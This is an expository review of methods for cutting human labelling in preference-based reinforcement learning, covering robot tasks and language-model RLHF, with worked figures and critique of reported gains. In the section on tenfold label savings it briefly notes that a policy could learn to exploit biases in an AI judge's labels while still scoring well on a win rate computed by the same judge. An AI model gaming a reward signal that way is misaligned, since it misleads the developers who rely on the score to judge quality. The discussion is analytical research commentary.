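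Later methods add further checks. *LEASE* (2024) accepts a pseudo-label only if the reward model is confident and its uncertainty is low, and proves a tighter bound on the error rate for the pairs that pass. *PerSPL* (2026) trains its first reward model only on real answers. It then works in rounds, keeping the pseudo-labels fixed during each round and restarting the reward model from random weights before the next. Restarting doesn't remove every old mistake, because the new model trains on pseudo-labels from the old one. *PerSPL* also calibrates the model's confidence using only real answers. If only 85% of the predictions made with 99% confidence are right, calibration can reveal this, provided there are enough real answers to check.

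### Labels from a model that has seen the world

An outside model can correct mistakes that the reward model cannot detect. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human labeller entirely with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. A person writes one sentence describing the goal, such as opening a drawer. The vision-language model receives two images of the agent's behaviour, describes how well each meets the goal, and then picks the better one or reports no difference. The program discards pairs with no difference and fits a reward model to the rest.

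Wang and colleagues used up to 20,000 labels per task. On six of seven simulated tasks, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the true reward. On Sweep Into they did better, perhaps because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't needed to push it into the hole. The vision-language model made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress. Gemini-Pro did poorly at judging folded cloth, so the team used GPT-4V for that task, with only 500 labels because of a usage limit.

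A large vision-language model takes about five seconds per comparison, so 20,000 labels take 28 hours. That is no faster than a person.

### ROVED: asking only about doubtful pairs

ROVED, the method in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), gets most of its labels from a much smaller model. It also uses an oracle, which may be a person or a large vision-language model, whose answers are more reliable but more expensive.

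The smaller model, LIV, is a vision-language model that converts a sentence and an image into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The embeddings point in similar directions if the sentence fits the image, so the program scores each frame by the cosine of the angle between them. It adds up the scores over each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. Each label takes less than 0.009 seconds.

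The scores are rough. On recordings of an expert opening a door, they sometimes fall while the expert is making progress, and using them directly as a reward didn't solve the tasks. ROVED therefore checks each label against the reward model, with a filter adapted from *RIME*. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of q, their disagreement, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is −log q. The program keeps the label if the disagreement is below

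$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}+\beta_t s$$

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels the filter accepted last time, s is the spread of the disagreements, and β_t falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the program at first keeps every label to which the reward model gives at least a 2% chance. By the end it requires about 6%.

The program flips a label when the disagreement exceeds 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.1%. This in effect replaces the embedding model's answer with a pseudo-label from the reward model, at the same 99.9% confidence that SURF requires in its strictest setting. ROVED can therefore reinforce the reward model's confident mistakes, as SURF can.

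ROVED calls the labels between the two thresholds uncertain. Every 3,000 steps, the embedding model labels 128 pairs, and the oracle answers up to 32 of the uncertain ones. In the example above, a pair for which the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred has a disagreement of only 0.69, so the program keeps the embedding model's label without asking the oracle. The oracle sees pairs on which the two models clearly contradict each other, whereas PEBBLE selected pairs with predictions near 50%.

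### Teaching the embedding model

The oracle's answers also improve the embedding model. Ghosh and colleagues freeze LIV and add a small trainable network on top of its text embeddings and another on top of its image embeddings. They train these networks with the usual preference loss so that the summed scores agree with the oracle's answers.

The oracle mostly labels the agent's earlier, poorer behaviour, so the program also trains on experience that needs no labels. It predicts which action came between two consecutive images from their embeddings. This trains the added networks to detect small changes that matter for control, such as the gripper moving towards a handle. Without this training, the success rate rose at first but fell as the agent's behaviour moved away from what the oracle had labelled. Leaving the embedding model unadapted had a similar effect.

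The filter alone isn't enough. In *Preference VLM*, an earlier version of the work, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) filtered the embedding model's labels but used no human answers, and performance hardly improved. The reward model learned from wrong labels and was then used to filter new ones, which amplified the errors. ROVED begins with 250 oracle answers, which give both models some independent labels to learn from before filtering starts.

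### How many answers ROVED saved

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight robot-arm tasks, averaging five runs for each. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* gives the number of oracle labels with which ROVED matched PEBBLE on four of them:

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
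| Window Close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Button Press | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

ROVED reduced the number of oracle labels needed by two-thirds on Sweep Into and by about half on the other three tasks. With the same number of oracle labels, it also beat SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, which did only moderately better than PEBBLE. Choosing the oracle's questions at random worked fairly well, and sometimes better than PEBBLE, but not as well as choosing them with the filter.

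ROVED's reward model trained on 30,000 labels per task, most of them from the embedding model. The percentages are coarse because Ghosh and colleagues compared only a few budgets for each task. They based those budgets on the number of labels PEBBLE needed to succeed more than half the time, so a method can match PEBBLE without solving the task reliably.

The ROVED paper doesn't state who the oracle was in its main experiments, and the earlier version calls the answers human feedback. But a scripted teacher almost certainly gave them, because PEBBLE's runs with 15,000 and 25,000 labels on Drawer Open, each repeated five times, would have required 200,000 answers, or about 220 hours of a person's time. At that rate, about four seconds per answer, a person would need 5.6 hours to supply ROVED's 5,000 answers on that task, compared with 28 hours for PEBBLE's 25,000.

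In a separate test on some of the tasks, the oracle was a large vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, set up as in RL-VLM-F. ROVED needed 10,000 of Gemini's answers to do as well as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. No person answered in either case, so the savings are in computing time and fees.

The adapted embedding model could also help with a related task. Once it had been trained on opening a door, opening a drawer took 2,500 oracle labels, compared with 25,000 for PEBBLE. Ghosh and colleagues describe such results as cumulative savings of 75% to 90%, but these figures leave out the labels for the earlier task. In the 2025 version, closing a window took 1,000 labels and opening one then took another 500, while PEBBLE used 2,000 for each. The saving over both tasks is 62.5%, still more than the 50% on the first task alone.

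### Errors that average out and errors that don't

SURF's pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the person wants, because SURF computes them from the person's answers and the agent's experience. If two reward functions explain all the answers equally well, pseudo-labels can't show which one the person has in mind. They can only make the reward model more consistent with its designers' assumptions.

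The embedding model adds information because it has learned from other people's pictures and captions what an open door looks like, and the person's task description specifies that an open door is the goal. But a description such as "push and open a window" doesn't specify how gently the arm should push. If the person cares about that, the embedding model's labels may not reflect it, no matter how many there are.

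How much wrong labels matter depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose the embedding model picks the wrong segment 20% of the time, at random. By the information-theoretic measure used earlier, each label then carries about 0.28 times as much information as a correct one, so 29,000 labels carry as much as about 8,000 correct ones. The mistakes favour a fast robot in one pair and a slow one in the next, so they shrink the learned reward gaps but don't consistently favour the wrong behaviour.

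Now suppose instead that the embedding model prefers clips in which the gripper hides the handle, because they look more like pictures of someone opening a drawer. Every such clip leads to the same mistake. If the bias shifts the estimated weight of a feature by b, and each comparison is close to even, the expected squared error after n labels is roughly

$$b^2+\frac{4}{n}$$

The second term is the random error from the previous section, where 100 comparisons gave a standard error of 0.2. It shrinks as labels accumulate, while the first term doesn't change. With 29,000 labels and a bias of 0.1, the squared error is about 0.0101, the same as with 395 unbiased answers. With a bias of 0.3, it is 0.090, the same as with 44 unbiased answers. Machine labels can therefore be worthwhile when their bias is small and human answers are very scarce, but labels from a moderately biased model can be less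 useful than three minutes of human labeling.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that learn from their own most common answer. Sampling more answers helps if a wrong answer was the most common by chance, but not if the model usually gives the wrong answer. The paper proves an error bound that includes a term for the mismatch between pseudo-labels and true preferences, and this term may not shrink as the number of examples grows.

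Frequent labeling errors reduce performance even when they are random. Rajaram and colleagues found that some methods lost up to 73% of their performance on some datasets as the error rate rose to 20%, and that every method, including their own, got worse at 40%.

Vision-language models are prone to repeating the same mistake. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that similarity scores depend heavily on the wording of the task and on how closely the images resemble the model's training data. Neither changes from one comparison to the next. The paper trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences, which avoids errors in fitting a reward model but still passes any bias in the labels on to the policy.

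Adding human answers to the same pool may not correct a shared bias. Suppose that, for some kinds of pair, people choose the better segment 90% of the time and the embedding model does so only 30% of the time. With 29 machine labels for every human one, the better segment gets 32% of the pooled labels. ROVED's fine-tuning can do more than adding answers to the pool, because a human answer changes the model that produces the later labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a video model only to measure how closely unlabelled trajectories match one another, and the program uses these matches to extend a handful of human labels to the rest. The person's answers still determine which behaviour is better, though the video model may match trajectories that the person would consider different.

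It also matters which labels people correct. In experiments with language models, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse during training. Correcting the pseudo-labels that most distorted the learning signal helped far more than correcting others, but the researchers needed the true answers to find them.

ROVED finds mistakes by checking where its two models disagree, so it will miss any mistakes they share. If the reward model has learned from the embedding model to give high scores to hidden handles, the disagreement is low and ROVED never sends those pairs to a person. The 250 initial answers might expose the problem, but they cover only early behaviour. A person could label 100 random pairs from later in training in about seven minutes. If the bias produced wrong labels for 5% of pairs, the sample would have a 0.6% chance of including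 none of them.

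## Rankings, ratings and the time people spend

A program can also get extra labels by working out what a person's answers imply. Someone who prefers segment A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so two answers yield three labels. Hwang, Lee and colleagues used this property, called transitivity, to build SeqRank, a method they described in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They measure its efficiency as the number of labelled pairs per answer, which is 1 for ordinary comparisons.

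### Choosing the next opponent

SeqRank compares each new segment with one the person has already judged. The sequential scheme uses the segment that arrived just before, and the root scheme uses the best segment so far.

In an example from Hwang and colleagues, the first eight segments have true total rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 7, in that order. Both schemes ask a person for seven answers. In the sequential scheme, the rewards fall from 8 to 6 to 4 to 3, so the program can infer that 8 beats 4 and 3 and that 6 beats 3, for a total of ten labels. In the root scheme, 5 beats 2 and 1 but loses to 8, which then beats every later segment. The program infers that 8 also beats 2 and 1, for a total of nine labels.

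The original example continues with segments worth 9 and 10. In the root scheme, each beats the current best and therefore every earlier segment, which adds 8 and then 9 labels. Nine answers now yield 26 labels in the root scheme and 15 in the sequential one.

The average for the root scheme is easy to work out. If n segments have appeared in random order, the next one is the best so far with probability 1/(n + 1), and it then adds n labels. Otherwise it adds one. The average is 2n/(n + 1) labels per answer, which approaches 2 as n grows. Over M segments, the expected total is

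$$2\Big(M-\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

or 10.6 labels for eight segments.

In the sequential scheme, the program can infer the order of two segments k places apart only if the segments steadily improve or steadily worsen from one to the other, which has probability 2/(k + 1)!. Adding up these probabilities gives 1.44 labels per answer in a long sequence. Hwang and colleagues report 1.392 because their formula undercounts slightly, though not enough to affect their argument. For four segments, it gives an average of 3.72 labels, while counting all 24 possible orders gives 3.75.

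### More labels than information

A complete ranking of eight segments implies 28 pairwise labels, but it carries at most log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits of information because there are only 8! = 40,320 possible rankings. Using merge sort, a person can produce the ranking with at most 17 comparisons. Sorting four pairs takes 4 comparisons, merging them into two lists of four takes up to 3 per list, and merging those lists takes up to 7 more. The other labels follow from these answers.

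A label count can be misleading. The root scheme produces about 50% more labels than seven separate comparisons, but its seven answers carry 25% less information, an average of 5.2 bits instead of the 7 bits from separate comparisons with even odds. They carry less because later answers are easier to predict. By the eighth segment, the current best has a 7 in 8 chance of winning, so the answer is fairly predictable.

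A reward model's rankings are also transitive without extra labels. The model gives each segment a total reward, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Adding a label that says A is better than C can only push the totals further apart or give some answers more weight in training. If SeqRank works better than ordinary comparisons, part of the reason may be that it compares different segments.

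### Results with a scripted teacher

Hwang and colleagues added SeqRank to Meta-Reward-Net and gave each scheme the same number of scripted answers. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs. The last column is SAC trained on the true reward:

| Task | Answers | Ordinary pairs | Sequential | Root | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 200 | 690 | 716 | 739 | 887 |
| Walker, walking | 400 | 863 | 884 | 908 | 957 |
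| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 354 | 480 | 729 | 843 |
| Door Open (success) | 10,000 | 78% | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| Drawer Open (success) | 20,000 | 65% | 72% | 90% | 100% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 10,000 | 68% | 56% | 88% | 89% |

The root scheme did best on all 11 tasks tested. Over the five walking, running and hopping tasks, it raised the average return by 29%, although nearly two-thirds of that gain came from Quadruped. On the six robot-arm tasks, it raised the average success rate from 66% to 82%.

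The sequential scheme should produce about 40% more labels than ordinary comparisons, but it hardly changed the average success rate on the arm tasks. This suggests that the root scheme's advantage comes at least partly from comparing everything with a good segment. Hwang and colleagues suggest that dependence among inferred labels is another reason. Their bound on the reward model's error on new pairs shrinks at the same rate for the root scheme as for ordinary comparisons, but more slowly for the sequential scheme.

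### How one wrong answer spreads

If the person makes one mistake in the eight-segment example and prefers the segment worth 5 to the one worth 8, the root scheme keeps 5 in the comparisons. When 5 then loses to 6, the program infers that 6 also beats 8. Later, 7 beats 6, and the program infers that 7 beats 8 too. The seven answers produce 16 labels, and three are wrong. The best segment now ranks below three others, and the person doesn't see it again in that session.

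If a person gets one answer in ten wrong at random, a direct answer is right 90% of the time, but a label inferred from two answers (A beats C because A beats B and B beats C) is right only about 84% of the time. Inferred labels are more accurate if people mostly make mistakes on close pairs, because A is usually further from C than from B.

The answers alone can't reveal such mistakes, because SeqRank skips any comparison whose result it can already infer, so the answers never contradict one another. Repeating a few comparisons would expose some of the errors but reduce the saving in human effort.

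SeqRank's analysis also assumes that people always have a preference. Someone may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, but still prefer A to C because the small differences add up. A tie or a "can't tell" answer is hard to use in a chain of inferences.

### SeqRank with people

Thirty-five people used the three schemes to teach Cheetah to run. Five trained the agent from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 used 20 answers to adjust an agent already trained on answers from a scripted teacher. Agents trained from scratch earned 47.7% more reward with the root scheme than with ordinary comparisons, and 38.6% more with the sequential scheme. With the scripted teacher, the gains on the same task with 200 answers were much smaller, at 7% and 4%. Only five people trained agents from scratch, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

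People also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more satisfaction and less stress. The averages were 2.20 for ordinary comparisons, 3.00 for the sequential scheme and 3.93 for the root scheme, and the differences were statistically significant. People said it was convenient to compare each new segment with their favourite so far. They also had fewer segments to watch, since 20 answers involve 21 segments in the root scheme and 40 in ordinary comparisons. This probably saved time, but the main results don't include answer times.

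### Comparing groups in a fixed time

Kompatscher and colleagues controlled for time by giving people 21 minutes with pairs and 21 with groups. Hoppers taught with groups earned an average return of 1,043, against 648 for those taught with pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants also had half an hour of training with the two interfaces, which would be worthwhile for a long project but not for one 21-minute session.

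Judging one group of eight clips better than another group of eight could yield 64 labels, one for each possible pair. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour. Their program instead uses eight pairs, with each clip appearing once. This gives a single judgement less influence on the reward model. It is also likely to produce fewer wrong labels, which occur when a clip from the worse group is better than the one it is paired with.

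A simulation on six tasks tested whether labels from groups are worth as much as labels from ordinary pairs. Every method got the same number of labels, and returns were rescaled so that tasks were comparable. The average rescaled return was 0.58 with ordinary pairs and about zero with groups chosen by reward-model disagreement. It was 0.92 with groups chosen by the simulated user, but the lead over pairs wasn't statistically significant. The simulated user used the true returns to choose groups that covered the whole range from bad to good behaviour, whereas a person has to judge this from video clips.

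The researchers also used groups to teach behaviours that had no reward function. Teaching a double backflip took 1,032 labels and 34 minutes, or 2.0 seconds per label. Each label took 3.5 seconds for teaching Cheetah to stand up and 3.9 seconds for teaching Walker to do the splits, about as long as the 2017 contractors spent on an ordinary comparison.

### Rating one clip at a time

People can also rate clips individually, so they watch only one clip per answer. If they use six ratings equally often, each answer carries up to 2.6 bits, compared with at most one bit for choosing between two clips. Ratings can also show that two clips are both bad, which a comparison can't.

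*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* presents R4, a method that uses ratings only for their order. The program draws one clip from each of the n rating classes, predicts their total rewards and ranks the predictions from 0 to n − 1. It then trains the reward model to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat R_i-c_i)^2$$

where R̂ is a clip's predicted rank and c is the person's rating. If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. True ranks jump when two clips swap places, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

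Ratings, like rankings, order many more pairs of clips than the number of answers people give. A hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes order 4,000 pairs but carry at most 232 bits of information. One badly misjudged clip puts many of those pairs in the wrong order. If errors are random, R4 in effect fits the average rating that similar clips receive. It can therefore still learn the right order unless worse clips get higher ratings on average.

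With scripted answers on six walking, running and standing tasks, R4 matched or beat PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. On three tasks it learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and on four it reached a higher final return. Each method received the same number of answers, so a person using R4 would have watched half as many clips.

Eight people then rated clips from one or both of two tasks, Reacher and Hopper. Seven people each rated 159 Reacher clips and six each rated 115 Hopper clips, and the researchers trained each reward model on a random 100 of each person's ratings. People chose how many rating levels to use, from 4 to 12. Some gave a particular level to only one clip, so their ratings carried less information than ratings spread evenly across the levels would.

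On Hopper, R4's agents earned an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for an older rating method using the same ratings. R4 also did better on Reacher, where it did only slightly worse with people's ratings than with scripted ones, even though people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns.

Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, and mental demand at 2.29. The researchers added this survey partway through, so the first three people didn't complete it. The whole session took about an hour, but that included instructions, practice and questionnaires, so it doesn't give a reliable time per rating. Nobody in this study gave comparisons, so the workload scores show that rating was fairly easy but not that it was easier than comparing. The paper cites earlier work by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less demanding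 than comparisons.

### Counting minutes instead of answers

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed each answer and plotted performance against the person's total time. They taught a simulated car to drive around a track without leaving the road. The program first learned a simulator of the game from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, making some deliberate mistakes, and judged clips from those drives.

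In one version, the person labelled single frames as good, neutral or unsafe. In the others, they compared clips of 20 steps. The table gives the average time per answer and the amount of feedback behind each method's best model:

| Type of answer | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one frame | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Preference | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| Preference, with "equal" allowed | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
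| Preference with a safety reason | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

Preferences needed 77% fewer answers than frame labels but only 3% less time. They were still the better choice, because after 20 minutes of feedback, all three types of preference led to considerably higher returns than frame labels did.

The time spent answering questions is only part of the time people spend. An older method, ReQueST, computes new clips between rounds of questions, and each clip took over three minutes to generate. Its best model required 102 minutes of labelling and 242 minutes of waiting. Letting the person drive for five minutes replaced all that waiting. Questions that nobody can answer also take time. In a check with a second person, both labellers skipped 172 of 600 questions, partly because the learned simulator sometimes produced garbled pictures.

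One person did most of the labelling. The second person's times were similar, at 6.39 seconds for a plain preference and 8.09 with a reason. Both knew the task well, so beginners might need longer.

### Asking for reasons

Adding a safety reason took little extra time because it sometimes replaced the preference question. The person first marked each clip as safe or unsafe. If only one was safe, the program recorded a preference for it, and if neither was, it recorded a tie. The person chose between the clips only when both were safe. The main labeller took 0.52 seconds longer than when giving preferences with "equal" allowed, but individual answer times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

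The reason for a preference affected the strength of its label. A preference for a safe clip over an unsafe one got a label of 1, while a preference between two safe clips got 0.75. With a label of 0.75, the training loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, while with a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss. The effect is like label smoothing applied only to pairs of safe clips, so avoiding the grass takes priority over driving fast.

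From 300 answers onwards, the car trained with reasons spent much less time on the grass than the cars trained on plain preferences. Those cars still hadn't matched it after 500 answers, so reasons saved labels for someone who mainly cared about safety. But the car trained with reasons also earned less reward because it slowed down for bends, so the saving doesn't extend to driving performance in general.

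The reasons also made some mistakes less harmful. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips at random, the car still stayed off the grass almost completely. But performance collapsed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. The two labellers disagreed less on these more important answers, differing on only 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of the pairs of safe clips that both had answered.

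A human-robot interaction project offers weaker evidence for collecting reasons along with preferences. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked which of two routes taken by a simulated off-road robot was preferred, and asked for tags explaining why, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They collected 350 answers and trained one network to predict both the preferences and the tags. The robot's policy then learned from a hand-written task reward plus a small amount of the learned reward.

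They compared this with preferences alone and with a regularisation penalty, which discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward from step to step. The results below use the larger of two weights on the learned reward. Three people who didn't know which policy they were watching gave the ratings in the last column:

| Training | Success rate | Share of choices in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
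| With reason tags | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reason tags helped a lot compared with preferences alone, especially in the judges' choices, but regularisation helped more and takes no human effort. With the smaller weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate (78.3%, against 75.0% for regularisation alone), while the judges liked the combination and regularisation alone about equally. The tags may have worked partly by preventing overfitting, which regularisation can also do.

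Nayak and colleagues used the same 350 answers throughout, so their results don't show whether tags reduce the number of answers needed. They also didn't measure how long tagging took or how tiring people found it. Choosing from a list of tags may well take longer than marking clips as safe or unsafe, since it is an extra question.

### When a richer answer is worth the time

Asking for more detailed answers saves a person time only if it reduces the number of answers enough to offset the extra time each one takes. An answer took 7.88 seconds with a reason and 7.09 seconds without, so asking for reasons would have to cut the number of answers by about 10% just to keep the total time the same. If choosing tags doubled the time per answer, the number of answers would have to fall by half.

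Kompatscher and colleagues show that experts can produce more labels in the same time with group comparisons, but they don't show convincingly that the trained agents are better. There is good evidence that SeqRank's root scheme produces better agents from the same number of scripted answers, and people preferred using it, but a timed comparison is still missing. R4's reduction in the number of clips watched was also measured with scripted answers. The strongest evidence about time comes from the driving task, and it depends almost entirely on one person.

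Some conditions in these studies also favoured richer answers. The sessions were short, and most gave people clear instructions about what counted as good behaviour. Many participants were specialists, including Kompatscher's ten and three of the eight people who rated clips for R4, but a demanding interface could put off someone new to it.

I would try the root scheme first because it asks for the same simple choice between two clips and people seem to like it, though it would still need occasional repeat questions to catch mistakes. Asking whether a clip is safe also seems worthwhile when safety matters more than speed. The case for longer lists of reasons is much weaker until someone compares them with plain preferences, with people spending the same number of minutes on each and regularisation used in both.

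## Fewer labels for language models

Developers also use comparisons to train chatbots, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula. A rater reads a prompt and two complete answers, then picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a single number, so there are no per-step rewards to add up, and the answer is not part of a longer trajectory.

The policy is a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has already learned from a vast amount of text, and usually from examples of good answers too, so unlike an untrained robot policy, it can perform the basic task from the start by writing readable answers to the very first prompt. The reward model usually starts from a language model as well, so it doesn't need labels to learn what a sentence means. Label counts still run to tens or hundreds of thousands, probably because prompts can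 be about anything.

Reading two long answers also takes longer than watching two clips. At one minute per comparison, 200,000 labels would take about 3,300 hours, and 20,000 would take about 330.

### Updating after every 64 answers

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to reduce the number of labels needed to train a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. They started from a standard offline method, which collects every label on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model to those labels, and then trains the policy.

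Their online method processes prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, and a labeler makes one choice between two of them. The method then updates the reward model and the policy before the next batch. With 20,000 labels, there are more than 300 rounds of updates. Every comparison uses the current policy's output, as in QPA's robot tasks.

To update the policy, the program takes a pair of answers and asks the reward model for the probability p that the first is better. It then makes the first answer more or less likely in proportion to

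$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

and does the same for the second answer, with 1 − p in place of p. The small positive number ε is what the team calls an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.8 and there is no nudge, the signals are +0.3 and −0.3. With an ε of, say, 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25.

The nudge matters because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Saving an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that making a bad answer less likely doesn't control what becomes more likely instead. Repeated updates could therefore move the policy towards text that resembles neither answer, and the nudge would pull it back towards text it already produces.

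Only one in four of the policy's training pairs has a label. For each labelled prompt, the policy trains on the pair the rater compared and on the pair of answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then trains on two unlabelled pairs, also chosen by predicted reward, for each of 64 further prompts. Updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than the full online method.

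### A hundred opinions about each answer

The full method also chooses which two of the 16 answers to compare. It uses an epistemic neural network, a network built to represent its own uncertainty. Most of the network is shared. On top of it sit one small network for the main reward estimate, r̂₀, and 100 pairs of other small networks. Each pair gives its own version of the reward for answer y to prompt x:

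$$\hat r_z(x,y)=\hat r_0(x,y)+h_z(x,y)+g_z(x,y),\qquad z=1,\dots,100$$

The network h_z has random weights that never change. The network g_z learns from the labels, so it can correct for h_z on the kinds of answer that the labels cover. The random differences remain on other kinds of answer, so the 100 versions continue to disagree there. This may avoid the problem that Driss and colleagues found with an ordinary ensemble, whose members soon became nearly identical. The extra networks add less than 5% to the model's size.

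Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. Like the 2017 system, the program chooses among them by ensemble disagreement, but it uses 100 versions of the reward instead of three.

One prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The rule's lowest-ranked pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. Its highest-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral". For a longer prompt about a historical document, the top pair contained two detailed explanations with different reasoning. Such pairs may well be informative, but a person would take longer to judge them than two near-copies.

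### The measured tenfold gain

The full method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts not used in training, that a judge would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, gave all of these labels in place of people, and it also computed the win rate. Google had trained it on human feedback, and its choices varied randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Asghari and colleagues argue that it behaves in more complex ways than the nine-billion-parameter models they trained, so the results should be more likely to carry over to people. That is reasonable, but a policy that learned to exploit some bias in the Gemini model's labels would still get a high win rate, because the win rate reflects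 the same bias.

Training for too long can't explain the offline method's poor result, because the program saved its policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of prompts. But offline training was still the weakest method in the comparison. An intermediate version, which retrained both models after every 25,600 labels on answers from the latest policy, did better, as did online training with randomly chosen pairs. The tenfold figure therefore combines the benefits of online updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. The paper reports large gains from both online learning and uncertainty-guided choice, but doesn't give a separate label saving for each. It also omits some details needed to reproduce the results.

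### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the offline one. They had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so nobody has run either side of that comparison. They fitted this curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve reaches a 50% win rate, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The formula assumes that every method's win rate keeps rising towards 100%, with no plateau or decline, and that each tenfold increase in labels removes the same fraction of the remaining losses. The projection extends the online curve to five times the largest possible run and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

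The projected gain is very sensitive to b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The measured result is good evidence that the online method needs far fewer labels with this simulated rater, but the projection is closer to a guess because it assumes that both curves keep their shape.

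### Pairs for a reward model and pairs for a policy

The online method uses its labels only to fit the reward model, which then picks pairs for training the policy. Many developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that different pairs work best for fitting a reward model and for DPO.

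The team collected answers to each of about 60,000 prompts from 30 language models of very different sizes. An epistemic neural network estimated the quality of each answer and its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two answers to compare. The language model Qwen 3 235B served as the judge, scoring answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Its judgments matched people's 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. They then used each rule's pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot with DPO.

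Among the main rules, InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random plausible score for each answer, picks the answer with the highest score, and then repeats the draw to find a second strong answer. The team's own DRTS reverses the second draw, so it pairs an answer that looks good with one that looks bad. Their other rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one answer could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin. DeltaQwen uses no judge and treats a large Qwen model's answer as better than a tiny one's.

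The table gives the improvement over the starting model. The chatbot's score is an average over four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model's score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
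| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax and DRTS produced reward models of similar quality, with a difference below the 0.02 that the team treats as noise on that benchmark. But the chatbot trained on DRTS's pairs improved eight times as much as the one trained on InfoMax's. DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. In early experiments, labels from a reward model that scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the team's chosen judge also produced significantly worse chatbots.

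DPO seems to need pairs with a clear difference in quality. On the judge's five-point scale, the preferred and rejected answers were 2.8 points apart on average with DRTS, 0.5 with InfoMax and 0.3 with DTS. Comparing two excellent answers helps find the best one but teaches the chatbot little.

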